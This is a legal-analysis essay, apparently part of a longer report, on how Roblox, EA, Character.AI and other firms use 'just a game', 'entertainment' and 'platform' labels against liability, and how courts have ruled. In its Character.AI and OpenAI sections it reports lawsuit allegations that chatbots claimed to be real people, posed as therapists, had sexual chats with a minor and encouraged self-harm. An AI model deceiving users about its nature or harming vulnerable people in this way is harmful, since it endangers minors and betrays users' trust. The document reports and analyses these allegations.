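That ruling depended on how far existing gambling laws reach, and legislators can extend those laws. The ruling would be hard to defend as a general claim that Robux are unreal. People pay real money for them, and developers who earn them can convert them into ordinary currency, according to Roblox's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2020), the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

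### Players know this and consent

The law professor Joshua Fairfield argued in 2009 that virtual worlds are not separate from the real one, and that the effects people attribute to the magic circle, the supposed boundary between a game and ordinary life, come from the players' consent. This seems right, and it explains why the boundary moves from case to case. A company relying on consent would have to show that the injured person knew of the danger, was able to accept it, and did accept it.

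Sport shows how narrow the "only a game" argument can be. In a 1973 American football match, Charles Clark of the Cincinnati Bengals hit Dale Hackbart of the Denver Broncos on the back of the head out of frustration, injuring his neck. The trial judge ruled against Hackbart because he thought professional football was too violent for such a claim. An appeal court reversed that decision in 1979, because Hackbart had agreed to play football and its rules forbid such a blow.

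Consent is no defence against claims by people who never played the game, and it is a weak defence against claims by children, who can generally cancel their contracts under American law. According to Los Angeles County's *Complaint for Public Nuisance, Violations of California False Advertising Law*, filed against Roblox in February 2026, a child joins by entering a birth date, a username and a password. The sign-up page states that users under 18 agree that a parent has given permission, but the county alleges that Roblox does nothing to check.

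Courts have been sceptical of consent obtained this way. Roblox has tried to move lawsuits into arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial, arguing that its users agreed to it. In July 2025 a federal court held in *Murphy v. Roblox*, a case about children's purchases, that the company could not prove the parents had agreed. Roblox appealed, according to *Google and Roblox Defeat Videogame Addiction Lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). That autumn a California judge also refused to order arbitration in a father's suit over alleged abuse (Romero and Kofsky, 2025, *Judge rules against online platform Roblox*).

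Roblox has a better argument for consent than pointing to its sign-up page. Iowa's attorney general sued it in December 2025 under a consumer fraud law that treats a practice as unfair only if consumers could not avoid the injury. In its brief asking the court to dismiss the case, Roblox (2026) replied that nobody makes a user enter any particular game or answer any message, and that parents can use its controls or keep their children away. This argument is fair for dangers that parents can see, but weak if Roblox misdescribed the dangers, as Iowa alleges, because parents who believed the description never accepted the real risk.

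### Fiction is protected expression

American game companies have had their greatest success in court with this premise. To rely on it, a company must show that the harm came from what the game expressed. The First Amendment protects free speech, so it would not shield a console maker from liability for a console that caught fire. The early cases, though, depended more on whether anyone could have foreseen the harm than on free speech.

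Dungeons & Dragons is a tabletop game in which players play characters in an adventure that one of them narrates. Johnny Burnett, a boy in Kentucky, played it constantly for several years and killed himself in 1987. His mother, Sheila Watters, sued the publisher, TSR, saying that the game had taken over his mind and that TSR should have warned of the danger. The trial judge ruled for TSR in a 1989 *Memorandum Opinion*, holding that the First Amendment protected the game's booklets whether they were "literature or merely a game".

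The appeal court, the Sixth Circuit, reached the same result in *Watters v. TSR, Inc* (1990) without using the Constitution. The judges asked whether TSR could have foreseen the death. The booklets seemed never to mention suicide or guns, TSR had sold more than a million copies, and Johnny's mother had noticed nothing wrong. The judges reasoned that TSR could not examine every buyer's mental health, and could keep the game from all vulnerable people only by no longer selling it. They also knew of no court that had applied strict liability, under which a maker is liable even if it was careful, to words or pictures.

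Watters offered almost no evidence that the game was dangerous, only a sentence saying that she had since read about its "dangerous propensities" in the local paper and elsewhere. Kentucky law required manufacturers to warn of dangers they knew about, so documents showing that TSR knew its players were coming to harm might have changed the result. The ruling is therefore weak support for a company that constantly records what its users do.

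Twelve years later the same court heard a case about video games. In December 1997 Michael Carneal, aged 14, shot eight students at his school in Paducah, Kentucky, killing three. He had regularly played Doom, Quake and other shooting games. The parents of the dead girls sued the game makers and companies behind a film and some websites. They argued that this material had desensitised Carneal to violence and that its violence was a product defect.

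In *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2002), the Sixth Circuit found it "simply too far a leap" from shooting characters on a screen, as millions of people do, to shooting people in a classroom. The court drew on Kentucky law, under which a bar that keeps serving a drunk customer can be liable if he then crashes his car, but not if he shoots another customer, because a shooting is much less likely. The judges called foreseeability "a slippery concept" and conceded that their conclusion might look like a bare assertion.

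The judges also rejected the claim that the games were defective products. A game cartridge might be a product, but the parents were complaining about the ideas in it, which the judges did not consider products. The decision also rested partly on the First Amendment, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Dismissal of video game lawsuit upheld on appeal* (2002). A federal judge in Connecticut took a similar view the same year. A mother had sued the game maker Midway after a boy who was allegedly addicted to one of its games killed her son. She argued that games differ from other entertainment because the player controls a character, or even becomes one. The judge held that the game was still protected speech and was not a product under state law, according to Out-Law.

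The US Supreme Court first decided whether video games were speech in 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. California had banned the sale and rental of violent video games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. Seven of the nine justices voted to strike the law down, and Antonin Scalia wrote the opinion for five of them. He wrote that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, much as books and films do, and that they are protected even though they are interactive. He found no American tradition of restricting children's access to violent stories, and gave Grimms' fairy tales as an example of the violence in children's books. California therefore needed a compelling reason and a precisely drawn law. Its studies showed at most a small link between violent games and aggression, and one of its own experts had found similar effects from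 cartoons, which the state did not restrict.

Samuel Alito, joined by the chief justice, agreed only that the law was too vague. He suspected that playing a very realistic violent game might be quite different from reading about violence, and he wanted to leave legislators some room to regulate such games. Two other justices would have upheld the law.

*Brown* is hard to reconcile with the claim that something is only a game, because the court protected games as works that communicate ideas. A company can't easily use that reasoning while also saying that its product is too trivial to affect anyone. The case was also about a ban based on games' content, and it did not settle when a game maker must pay for an injury caused by something other than that content.

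*Angelilli v. Activision* (2025) came closer to that question. A boy known in court as D.G. began playing video games at six. His family said he became addicted, lost friends and flew into rages when his mother tried to limit his play, and they sued Roblox, Activision, Google, Apple and others. Judge April Perry dismissed the claims against Roblox. Goldman quotes her reasoning at length in *Section 230 and the First Amendment Curtail An Online Videogame Addiction Lawsuit*.

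The judge held that Section 230, which protects online services, barred claims about the games other people had made, which were most of the games on Roblox, and about the social life its users supplied. She held that the First Amendment protected Roblox's own characters, costumes and game-building tools. She thought "addictive" was another word for engaging, and that speech does not lose protection by being effective. When the family said they wanted different conduct rather than different content, she compared that to forbidding novelists to end chapters on cliffhangers. She also noted that their complaint used the word "content" 109 times. She let them amend it.

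The cliffhanger comparison works well against a complaint that a game is too absorbing, but less well against complaints about particular features. A novel does not sell its reader a currency or send a notification at bedtime, and a game company could change either feature without changing the story. Whether the First Amendment covers such design choices is still in dispute. Goldman, who has long argued for strong protection of online services, thinks the ruling is right and that courts that have allowed similar claims against social media are wrong.

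### Why courts accepted the argument

Judges had good reasons for these decisions. In each case, a story or image had supposedly caused harm by influencing a player to do something that nearly all other players never did. That influence is difficult to prove, and the theory has no obvious limit. If Doom's makers must pay for Carneal's crimes, a novelist might have to pay for a reader's. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), the free speech scholar Eugene Volokh gives the example of *Romeo and Juliet*, which makes teenage suicide romantic. He doesn't want a jury to decide whether that was reasonable, or writers to worry about what a tiny fraction of their audience will do.

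The "just a game" argument is much weaker when the harm doesn't come from the ideas a game expresses. A child who receives messages from a predator inside a game is not reacting to fiction, and neither is one who spends $500 on virtual costumes. In those cases, the game's resemblance to literature does little to protect the company, though Section 230 or consent still may.

Game companies have kept winning addiction cases since *Angelilli*. A federal court in Missouri ruled for Google and Roblox in *Courtright v. Epic Games* in August 2025. Soon afterwards, a judge in Georgia dismissed another gamer's claims because his complaint of more than 200 pages was too broad and vague, but left him free to file again (Field, 2025, *Google, Roblox Beat Gamer's Addiction Suit In Ga., For Now*). Families of the victims of the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, sued Activision over its war game Call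 of Duty, and the company has used the free speech defence against them (Dalton, 2025). The chatbot company Character.AI has relied on the game cases too, but a Florida judge was not persuaded in May 2025 (Goldman, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

The most detailed of the later rulings came in Iowa's case against Roblox. The Iowa District Court's *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss* (2026), dated 13 May, had to take the state's allegations as true, as courts do when a defendant asks for dismissal before any evidence is presented. The judge dismissed the claims about addictive gameplay, weak moderation, unsuitable content and ways around the chat filter, but let the state continue with its claims that Roblox let adults and children talk by default, did too little to check ages, gave parents too little control, failed to warn of known risks and used its currency in misleading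 or addictive ways. The judge divided the claims by whether Roblox might fix the problem without censoring what other people had published.

The claims about deception also survived, since Roblox had written the disputed statements itself. The judge agreed that some of them were too general to create liability alone, but others were specific promises, such as a safety review of every image, audio and video file that users upload. Roblox had also cited *Brown* and argued that Iowa could not dictate warnings or safety features to a creative gaming platform, but the judge called that defence premature. Roblox's wins in Iowa all came under Section 230, which applies equally to websites that have nothing to do with games.

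Plaintiffs are adjusting their claims. Crowell & Moring's *Gaming Addiction Litigation* (2026) describes a suit that an Alabama mother filed in April against Roblox and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. She accuses them of using random rewards to make their games addictive, especially to minors.

### Loot boxes as "surprise mechanics"

The best-known random reward is the loot box, a virtual package whose contents the buyer can't see before opening it. Electronic Arts (EA) sells such packs in Ultimate Team, a mode of its sports games. In the football version, players build a team from digital cards of real footballers, which come in these packs. Players can earn packs by playing or buy them with points that cost real money.

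On 19 June 2019 a committee of the UK Parliament questioned EA about loot boxes. Kerry Hopkins, its vice-president for legal and government affairs, said that EA didn't use that term and saw them as "surprise mechanics". She compared them with Kinder eggs, whose buyers enjoy not knowing which toy is inside, and said that EA's packs were ethical and fun.

EA told investors in its annual reports that net revenue from Ultimate Team was about $1.37 billion in the financial year that ended in March 2019, or 28% of the company's total. Two years later it was $1.62 billion. These figures include everything sold in the mode, not only packs, so packs alone earned somewhat less.

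EA did not contradict itself, since a product can be fun and earn a billion dollars, and Hopkins never said that the packs earned little. But the revenue makes it very hard to argue that nothing real happens when someone opens one. The Kinder egg comparison also leaves out how fast people can buy packs. A child who wants one particular footballer can open dozens of packs at home in an evening, probably more than the number of eggs a shop has in stock.

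Governments disagreed about whether to treat paid loot boxes as gambling. The parliamentary committee wanted British law to do so, but the government declined in 2022. British gambling law generally requires a prize worth money, and players had no official way to sell their cards for cash. Belgium's regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes broke its gambling law, and EA stopped selling points there. The Dutch regulator imposed a penalty of up to €10 million on EA, but the country's highest administrative court cancelled it in March 2022. The court saw the packs as part of a larger game of skill, and the law covered only separate games of chance.

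In the Netherlands, a virtual object can thus be stolen, but paying for a random one in EA's game is not gambling. The two rulings are consistent, because theft depends on what the victim lost, while the gambling case depended on what counts as a game of chance. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission avoided the question by using consumer protection law against the company behind the game Genshin Impact, which agreed to pay $20 million and stop selling loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent.

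### What Roblox calls itself

In February 2017 Roblox called itself the "#1 gaming site for kids and teens" on its website, according to Los Angeles County's complaint. When it prepared to sell shares in November 2020, it told investors that it was creating a category called "human co-experience", a new form of social interaction that drew on gaming, entertainment, social media and toys, and that some people called the metaverse. It expected its 3D worlds, which it called experiences, to become "increasingly engaging and indistinguishable from the real world". About 31 million people a day were using Roblox, for an average of 2.6 hours each.

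The label became a legal problem in May 2021, when Epic Games took Apple to court over the rules of its App Store. Apple wanted to show that Fortnite was a game. Epic preferred to call it a metaverse, which would help extend the case from games to all apps. Roblox was not a party, but Epic asked why Apple had approved it when Apple barred apps that worked as stores for other apps. Apple executive Trystan Kosmynka answered that neither Roblox nor the experiences inside it were games. He said games have a beginning, an end and challenges, while the experiences in Roblox were more like maps or worlds.

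Within days, Roblox had replaced "game" with "experience" and "player" with "people" across its website, as AppleInsider's *Roblox rebrands as 'experience' creation platform amid Epic Games v. Apple trial* reported. The timing suggests Roblox wanted to match Apple's testimony, since Apple could remove its app from every iPhone. But Roblox had already used "experience" throughout its 2020 filing, so the trial may only have sped up a change already under way.

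David Baszucki, Roblox's chief executive, continued to describe it as something larger than a game. In Stratechery's 2023 *An Interview with Roblox CEO David Baszucki About Advertising and AI*, he described a 3D simulation of the world where friends could play, work or learn, and might one day buy physical shoes. By late 2025, Roblox faced nearly 60 lawsuits alleging that it had failed to protect children from sexual exploitation. GamesBeat's *Roblox CEO faces backlash after comments on child safety and online predators* reports that when a podcast host asked Baszucki about predators, he called the problem an opportunity as well and asked how to build "the future of communication". Roblox told GamesBeat that it was deeply troubled by any incident that endangered a user, that it had launched 145 safety initiatives that year, and that it would require facial age checks before anyone could chat.

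In February 2026 Roblox described itself as a gaming platform to both investors and a court. In a letter to shareholders on 5 February, which Los Angeles County quotes, it called itself the "largest dedicated gaming platform for users aged 13 and under". Fifteen days later, in its Iowa brief, it called itself an "interactive online gaming platform" where people play "online games, called 'experiences'". These two documents count against the accusation that Roblox presents itself as a game in court and as a new society to investors.

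In the same brief, Roblox also describes itself as a provider of neutral tools when it relies on Section 230, as a "virtual forum" when it denies responsibility for what strangers do there, and as a video gaming platform when it claims free speech. All three descriptions can be true. A theatre that rents out its stage and also puts on its own plays is both a venue and a speaker, and Judge Perry had drawn roughly that distinction for Roblox. American procedure also lets a defendant offer alternative defences, even inconsistent ones.

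Roblox's statements about safety conflict more sharply. In 2020 it told investors that it had built in several systems to "ensure the safety of our users". In the Iowa case it argued that promises to parents, including one that it took "every precaution possible", were opinion or puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. It added that what counts as unsafe is a matter of opinion. The statements to investors and to the court are more than five years apart, so they don't meet a strict test for contradiction. Still, it is hard to reconcile presenting safety to investors as a feature of the product with telling a court that it is a matter of opinion.

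Roblox also told the Iowa court that it was not a "service" under the state's consumer law, because people can use it for free. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.36 billion, according to Los Angeles County. Roblox's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) tells shareholders that 12 billion hours of human interaction data every month give its AI work a "unique advantage". Those hours come mostly from people who play for free. The Iowa judge rejected the argument, pointing out that Roblox sells Robux for real money and that both sides agreed it also makes money from users' data. The judge added that exempting free products would leave a large loophole, because more and more of the economy works this way.

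## Character.AI: entertainment in court, general intelligence for investors

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, such as film heroes, celebrities, teachers, and companions that users design. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two Google engineers, left to found the company in November 2021 and released the chatbots to the public about a year later. By October 2026 the company was bankrupt. Shazeer called the product entertainment before anyone sued the company, whereas many firms have described their digital products that way after being sued. He also explained what the description would let his company do.

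### What the founder told his investor

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led a funding round of about $150 million for Character.AI in March 2023. That September, a16z posted *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, a conversation between Shazeer, then Character.AI's chief executive, and Sarah Wang, the a16z partner responsible for the investment (Shazeer and Wang, 2023).

Wang said users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform. Shazeer answered that entertainment was a $2 trillion industry made up of "imaginary friends that don't know you exist". He said that billions of people were lonely and that keeping them company was a "cool first use case for AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.

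He then explained why the company had started with friends. Anyone launching an AI doctor would have to go slowly to make sure it didn't give false information. "But friends you can do really fast," he said. "It's just entertainment, it makes things up." He called making things up a feature. When Wang remarked that self-driving cars had to meet a different standard, he asked, "What standard do you hold a comic book you're reading to?" He wanted to push the technology ahead now, not "in 5 years when we solve all the problems".

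This is the "just a game" argument used as a business plan, because a company can release its product sooner if errors count as invention. The reasoning holds for a chatbot that plays a fictional character. But a chatbot, unlike a comic book, answers its reader, and Shazeer wanted a product that did more than tell stories. He said people liked "very mixed use cases that talk about everything", and that he had avoided tuning the model for any one use because special rules would not generalise. A company that invites such varied use can't expect people to treat every answer as fiction.

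Later in the conversation he said the goal was to be "an AGI company and a product-first company", and that he would love to be able to ask the model how to cure cancer.

In *Investing in Character.AI* (2023), published in March, Wang had given a16z's reasons for investing. She wrote that the platform sought to give everyone "deeply personalized, superintelligent AI companions that help them live their best lives". Her list of possible uses included gaming and entertainment, but also education, coaching, mental health and romance. To show what the product already did, she quoted one user whom a character had persuaded not to drop out of high school, and another whom characters had supported emotionally. She also valued the conversations because the company fed them back into its model, which improved as more people talked to it.

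Both pages are publicity from a16z, which owned part of the company and states that such posts are not aimed at investors. The pitch deck that the founders showed to investors would be better evidence. Lawyers who later sued Shazeer cite the deck as evidence that he aimed to build AGI and make it "available to the world".

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. That autumn his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company (legally Character Technologies), its founders and Google. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that hers was the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide. The document also reproduces the main ruling and several later filings.

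Garcia claimed that the app was defective, that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn of the dangers, and that it had profited unfairly from her son's subscription and data. She alleged that chatbots had sexual conversations with him. She also accused the company of deceiving users, because many characters insisted they were real people and some presented themselves as licensed therapists. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

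She sued Google because the founders had developed the technology there. According to her complaint, Google had refused to release their earlier chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google later supplied computing power to Character.AI, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire both founders.

In January 2025 the company asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote, and that product liability law did not apply because the app was a service. In a later reply brief, the company compared its chatbots to non-player characters, the figures in a video game that the software controls, and to people whom users meet on social media.

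On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed Garcia's claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on her, but let the other claims continue, including those against Google. For this ruling, Conway took Garcia's factual allegations as true.

The publisher of Dungeons & Dragons had won its case because it could not have foreseen a player's death. Conway found that Garcia's complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the risks, partly because Google employees had studied how people read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. If those allegations were true, the defendants had created a foreseeable danger by releasing the app and had a duty to reduce it.

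### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. The Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it barred from buying beer, and she thought Character.AI was in a similar position. But "at this stage" she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbots' output was speech.

Conway objected that the company had said its chatbots were like game characters without showing how. The Supreme Court had protected games in *Brown* because they communicate ideas. Conway concluded that words count as speech only if they are expressive, so she had to ask whether a chatbot's words express anything.

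Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in a 2024 case about social media. When a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that favour a certain view, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. Barrett wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when the owners instead tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave a language model to decide what that means. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation.

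Garcia's lawyers wanted a stricter test, under which output is speech only if somebody intended to express something. Conway agreed with the company that courts designed that test for conduct such as flag burning, but she still required words to be expressive.

The law professor Eric Goldman sharply criticized the ruling, calling it plainly wrong to doubt that words strung together are speech. He thought the real question was whose speech they were, and that the company had confused the judge by relying on its listeners' rights without saying who was speaking. The company might have done this, in his view, so that it could still deny being the publisher of the chatbots' words if someone sued it for defamation.

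Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, objected to the use of Barrett's opinion in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He pointed out that Barrett was discussing how platforms select and remove other people's posts, whereas a chatbot writes new sentences. He also found it odd to look for a human editor's choice in a case about the rights of readers. In his view, the user's part in the conversation made no difference, since the Supreme Court had compared interactive games with children's books in which readers choose what happens next. The free speech group FIRE filed a brief in the case arguing that the First Amendment must protect AI output as it protects expression made with any other tool (FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*).

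The critics seem right about the narrow point. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, readers would lose something the First Amendment protects, whoever or whatever wrote the criticism. But that doesn't mean the company should have won, since people can be liable for fraud and defamation even when they use only words. Garcia made a similar point to the senators when she said that an adult who had sent her son the same sexual messages would be in prison. She saw the First Amendment defence as a way for companies to keep designing such chatbots.

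### Whether the app is a product

Conway compromised on product liability. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, which had protected the makers of Dungeons & Dragons and Doom. But in 2022 a Florida trial court let an injured person bring a product claim against the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver. That claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

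Conway found that some of Garcia's complaints were about content, such as the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and others were about the app's design. The design complaints were that the company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and programmed its characters to imitate human mannerisms. She held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

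She also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This makes the category of design very wide, because a lawyer can trace almost any bad conversation to a missing safeguard.

Goldman argues that the distinction between design and expression fails, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does, and its design is part of the developer's expression. The mannerisms Garcia complained about support his argument. She said that characters wrote "Uhm" and "Heh" and displayed moving dots as if they were typing. The dots would ordinarily count as a design feature, but a novelist could write "Uhm" in a line of dialogue.

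His objection is weaker for age checks, which the company could have added without changing what its characters wrote, whereas Doom's makers could not have removed the violence that the Paducah parents complained about without making a different game. Goldman replies that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks if the First Amendment forbids the government to require them, as he said it did "until we hear otherwise". In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. The First Amendment therefore no longer forbids all such requirements, though the ruling doesn't settle what a chatbot company must do.

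He also warned that the part of the ruling about Google could make anyone who supplies a language model strictly liable for what other companies build with it. Conway's reasoning was somewhat narrower. She relied on allegations that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and adapted its computing services to Character.AI's needs, which is more than most suppliers do for a customer.

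### Whether the two accounts conflict

Character.AI's statements to investors and to a judge mostly do not contradict each other, because they mostly concern different products, different times or different properties of a product. Critics could still accuse the company of promising investors general intelligence and then telling a judge that it ran something like a video game.

Shazeer gave both accounts in a single interview with his own investor. He used "entertainment" for the product he was selling and "AGI" for what he hoped the company would eventually build. When he asked the Florida court to drop him from the case in August 2025, his lawyers similarly said he had left Google to push the AI industry forward by showing what the technology could do "through an entertainment application". The company made its comparison with games after both founders had left. By then, according to Garcia's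 lawyers, its interim chief executive had given up AGI for a narrower vision of "AI entertainment".

The legal argument didn't require the product to be trivial either. A company can argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbots because they influence people profoundly.

The two accounts come closest to conflict over advice. In 2023 Shazeer said that accuracy mattered less because the company was offering friends, not doctors. The same year Wang listed mental health among the uses of AI companions, and boasted that a character had changed a student's mind about leaving school. Garcia alleged that the characters the platform recommended most often included some presented as mental health professionals. All three statements concern whether people would rely on what the same product told them, in roughly the same period. They don't quite contradict each other, because Wang was writing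 for a16z and mostly about the future, and because users can create characters themselves. But they show that the comic-book standard was wrong for this product. If a company avoids a doctor's duties because it isn't offering a doctor, it has to make sure its product doesn't pose as one.

### The settlement and what it left open

In the autumn of 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company describing its measures as "extraordinary steps" and in many respects "more conservative than our peers". The change shows the company could limit what minors did on the platform. It would not have proved Garcia's case, because American courts generally don't accept a later safety improvement as evidence that the earlier product was defective.

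Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's lawsuit and several others in January 2026 without announcing terms. The plaintiffs claimed that the chatbots had pushed teenagers towards self-harm and suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

So no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Conway never had to return to the speech question she had left open, and no appeal court reviewed her ruling, although the company had asked for permission to appeal early and FIRE had supported the request. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but it doesn't bind them. Section 230, which Roblox had used to win so many of its cases, plays no part in her order.

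The families held the company partly accountable by making it bear a cost. But the case ended before trial, so no court said what a chatbot company must do to make its product safe enough for a 14-year-old.

### The bankruptcy and the chat histories

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if nobody made a workable offer. In its court papers, it called itself "a first in kind" AI entertainment platform and cited high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that it owed more than $50 million.

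Goldman had warned that lawsuits might destroy the AI industry, and this bankruptcy is some evidence for that. But the company cited development costs as well as litigation, and it had lost its founders two years earlier. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

The company asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, people with existing claims usually have to seek payment from the proceeds instead of from the buyer.

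The assets included users' conversations. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, which they said covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their description of the data, which no court has tested. According to that description, each chat is linked to a user's profile, the company had given risk scores to users it flagged, and some people had confided in characters posing as a "therapist" or a "physician". Three years earlier, Shazeer had said that an AI doctor would take longer to launch.

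The states also say the company promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). In October the company had assured users that its privacy policy still protected their information. The company could answer that transferring a whole business is different from selling data by itself, and many privacy policies allow such a transfer. If a policy forbids the transfer, American bankruptcy law requires an independent privacy official to examine the sale before a judge can approve it.

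The states had asked for conditions from the start. By early November, 39 of them and the District of Columbia had set nine, and the company's draft sale contract contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder for the app and its data, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm incorporated the day before. Its $10 million offer placed no privacy limits on the buyer, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

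Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million. That was less than a hundredth of what Google's deal had been worth two years before. The chief executive, Colin Adams, said the new owner was committed to keeping the community safe.

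Garcia had told the Senate that the company refused to let her read her son's last messages, because it considered them trade secrets. Whether a buyer may have other children's conversations depends on the Delaware court, which will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

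## Platform, tool or service: labels that keep product liability away

Character.AI was unusual in comparing its chatbots to video game characters. Makers of general-purpose chatbots are more likely to tell a court that they run a platform, supply a tool or provide a service. To win a product liability case, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant supplied a product, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. Companies can use each label to contest a different part of that claim. "Platform" implies that someone else supplied whatever did the harm, "tool" implies that the user caused it, and "service" and "information" imply that there was no product.

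Companies have good reason to avoid calling a chatbot a "product". According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), if a chatbot is a product, it falls under a long-established body of law that some people would call "highly punitive".

Tarleton Gillespie, who studies media and technology, examined the label "platform" in *The Politics of 'Platforms'* (2010), using YouTube as his main example. When Google bought YouTube in October 2006 for $1.65 billion, Google's chief executive praised the "media platform" that YouTube's team had built. Gillespie pointed out that a platform can be a base for other people's software, a stage to speak from, or a flat raised surface, and that the company benefited from all these meanings. Users heard that anyone could speak there. Advertisers heard that they could launch products next to popular videos. Lawmakers heard that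 YouTube was a neutral surface and so not to blame for what people did on it.

YouTube could call itself a platform to each of these audiences without lying. Gillespie objected that the word hid the tension between them, because a company that ranks videos, removes some and sells advertising beside others does more than host them. His essay explains how a word can shape a policy debate, but it doesn't show that the word ever won a case. Judges apply legal definitions, and Section 230, the law that protects platforms most, doesn't use the word "platform" to define who gets its protection.

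### Platform: someone else supplied the content

Congress passed Section 230 a year after a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for an anonymous post because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that never looked at its users' posts would have been safer. Section 230 removed the penalty for moderating.

A company that relies on Section 230 has to show that it runs an online service, that the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of some material, and that someone else provided that material. If it succeeds, a judge can end the case before the company hands over any internal documents. The defense generally holds even if the company was careless. In 1995 an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and complained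 to AOL repeatedly, but a federal appeals court held in 1997 that he couldn't sue it for leaving the posts up.

Section 230 protects companies only for material that somebody else provided, which is a serious problem for chatbot developers. The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, and a developer trains the model that composes the chatbot's answers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated poetry and polemics would fall outside the protection. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said the same.

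Courts have protected search engines that automatically extract a few lines from a web page. One argument for protecting chatbots too is that a model learns from text other people wrote and writes only when a user asks. A chatbot that quotes a restaurant review is doing much the same as a search engine, but the comparison fails when it composes a reply that no one has ever written, which is most of what people use it for.

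No appeal court appears to have decided the question. Character.AI's case in Florida went ahead without it. Plaintiffs in other cases say that human-like design, lasting memory and features meant to keep people talking all fall outside the section, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

The closest appeal rulings concern recommendations, and they conflict. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it, was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's algorithm, in a case about the radicalisation of a mass murderer. If recommending a stranger's video counts as a company's own speech, it is hard to see why text written by its model would not. A developer that claims its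 model's words as its own speech also can't easily say that somebody else provided them, a dilemma that Eric Goldman suspected Character.AI of avoiding.

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI, but it never passed. Gorsuch thought the law already denied chatbots that protection, so for them the bill would only have confirmed his reading. A bill that Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced in December 2025 would repeal Section 230 itself two years after enactment.

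### Tool: the user misused it

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. MLex's *OpenAI* lists their claims, which include strict liability and negligence, both for defective design and for failure to warn. His parents call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* summarises the complaint, which alleges that Adam started using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, and that ChatGPT itself mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

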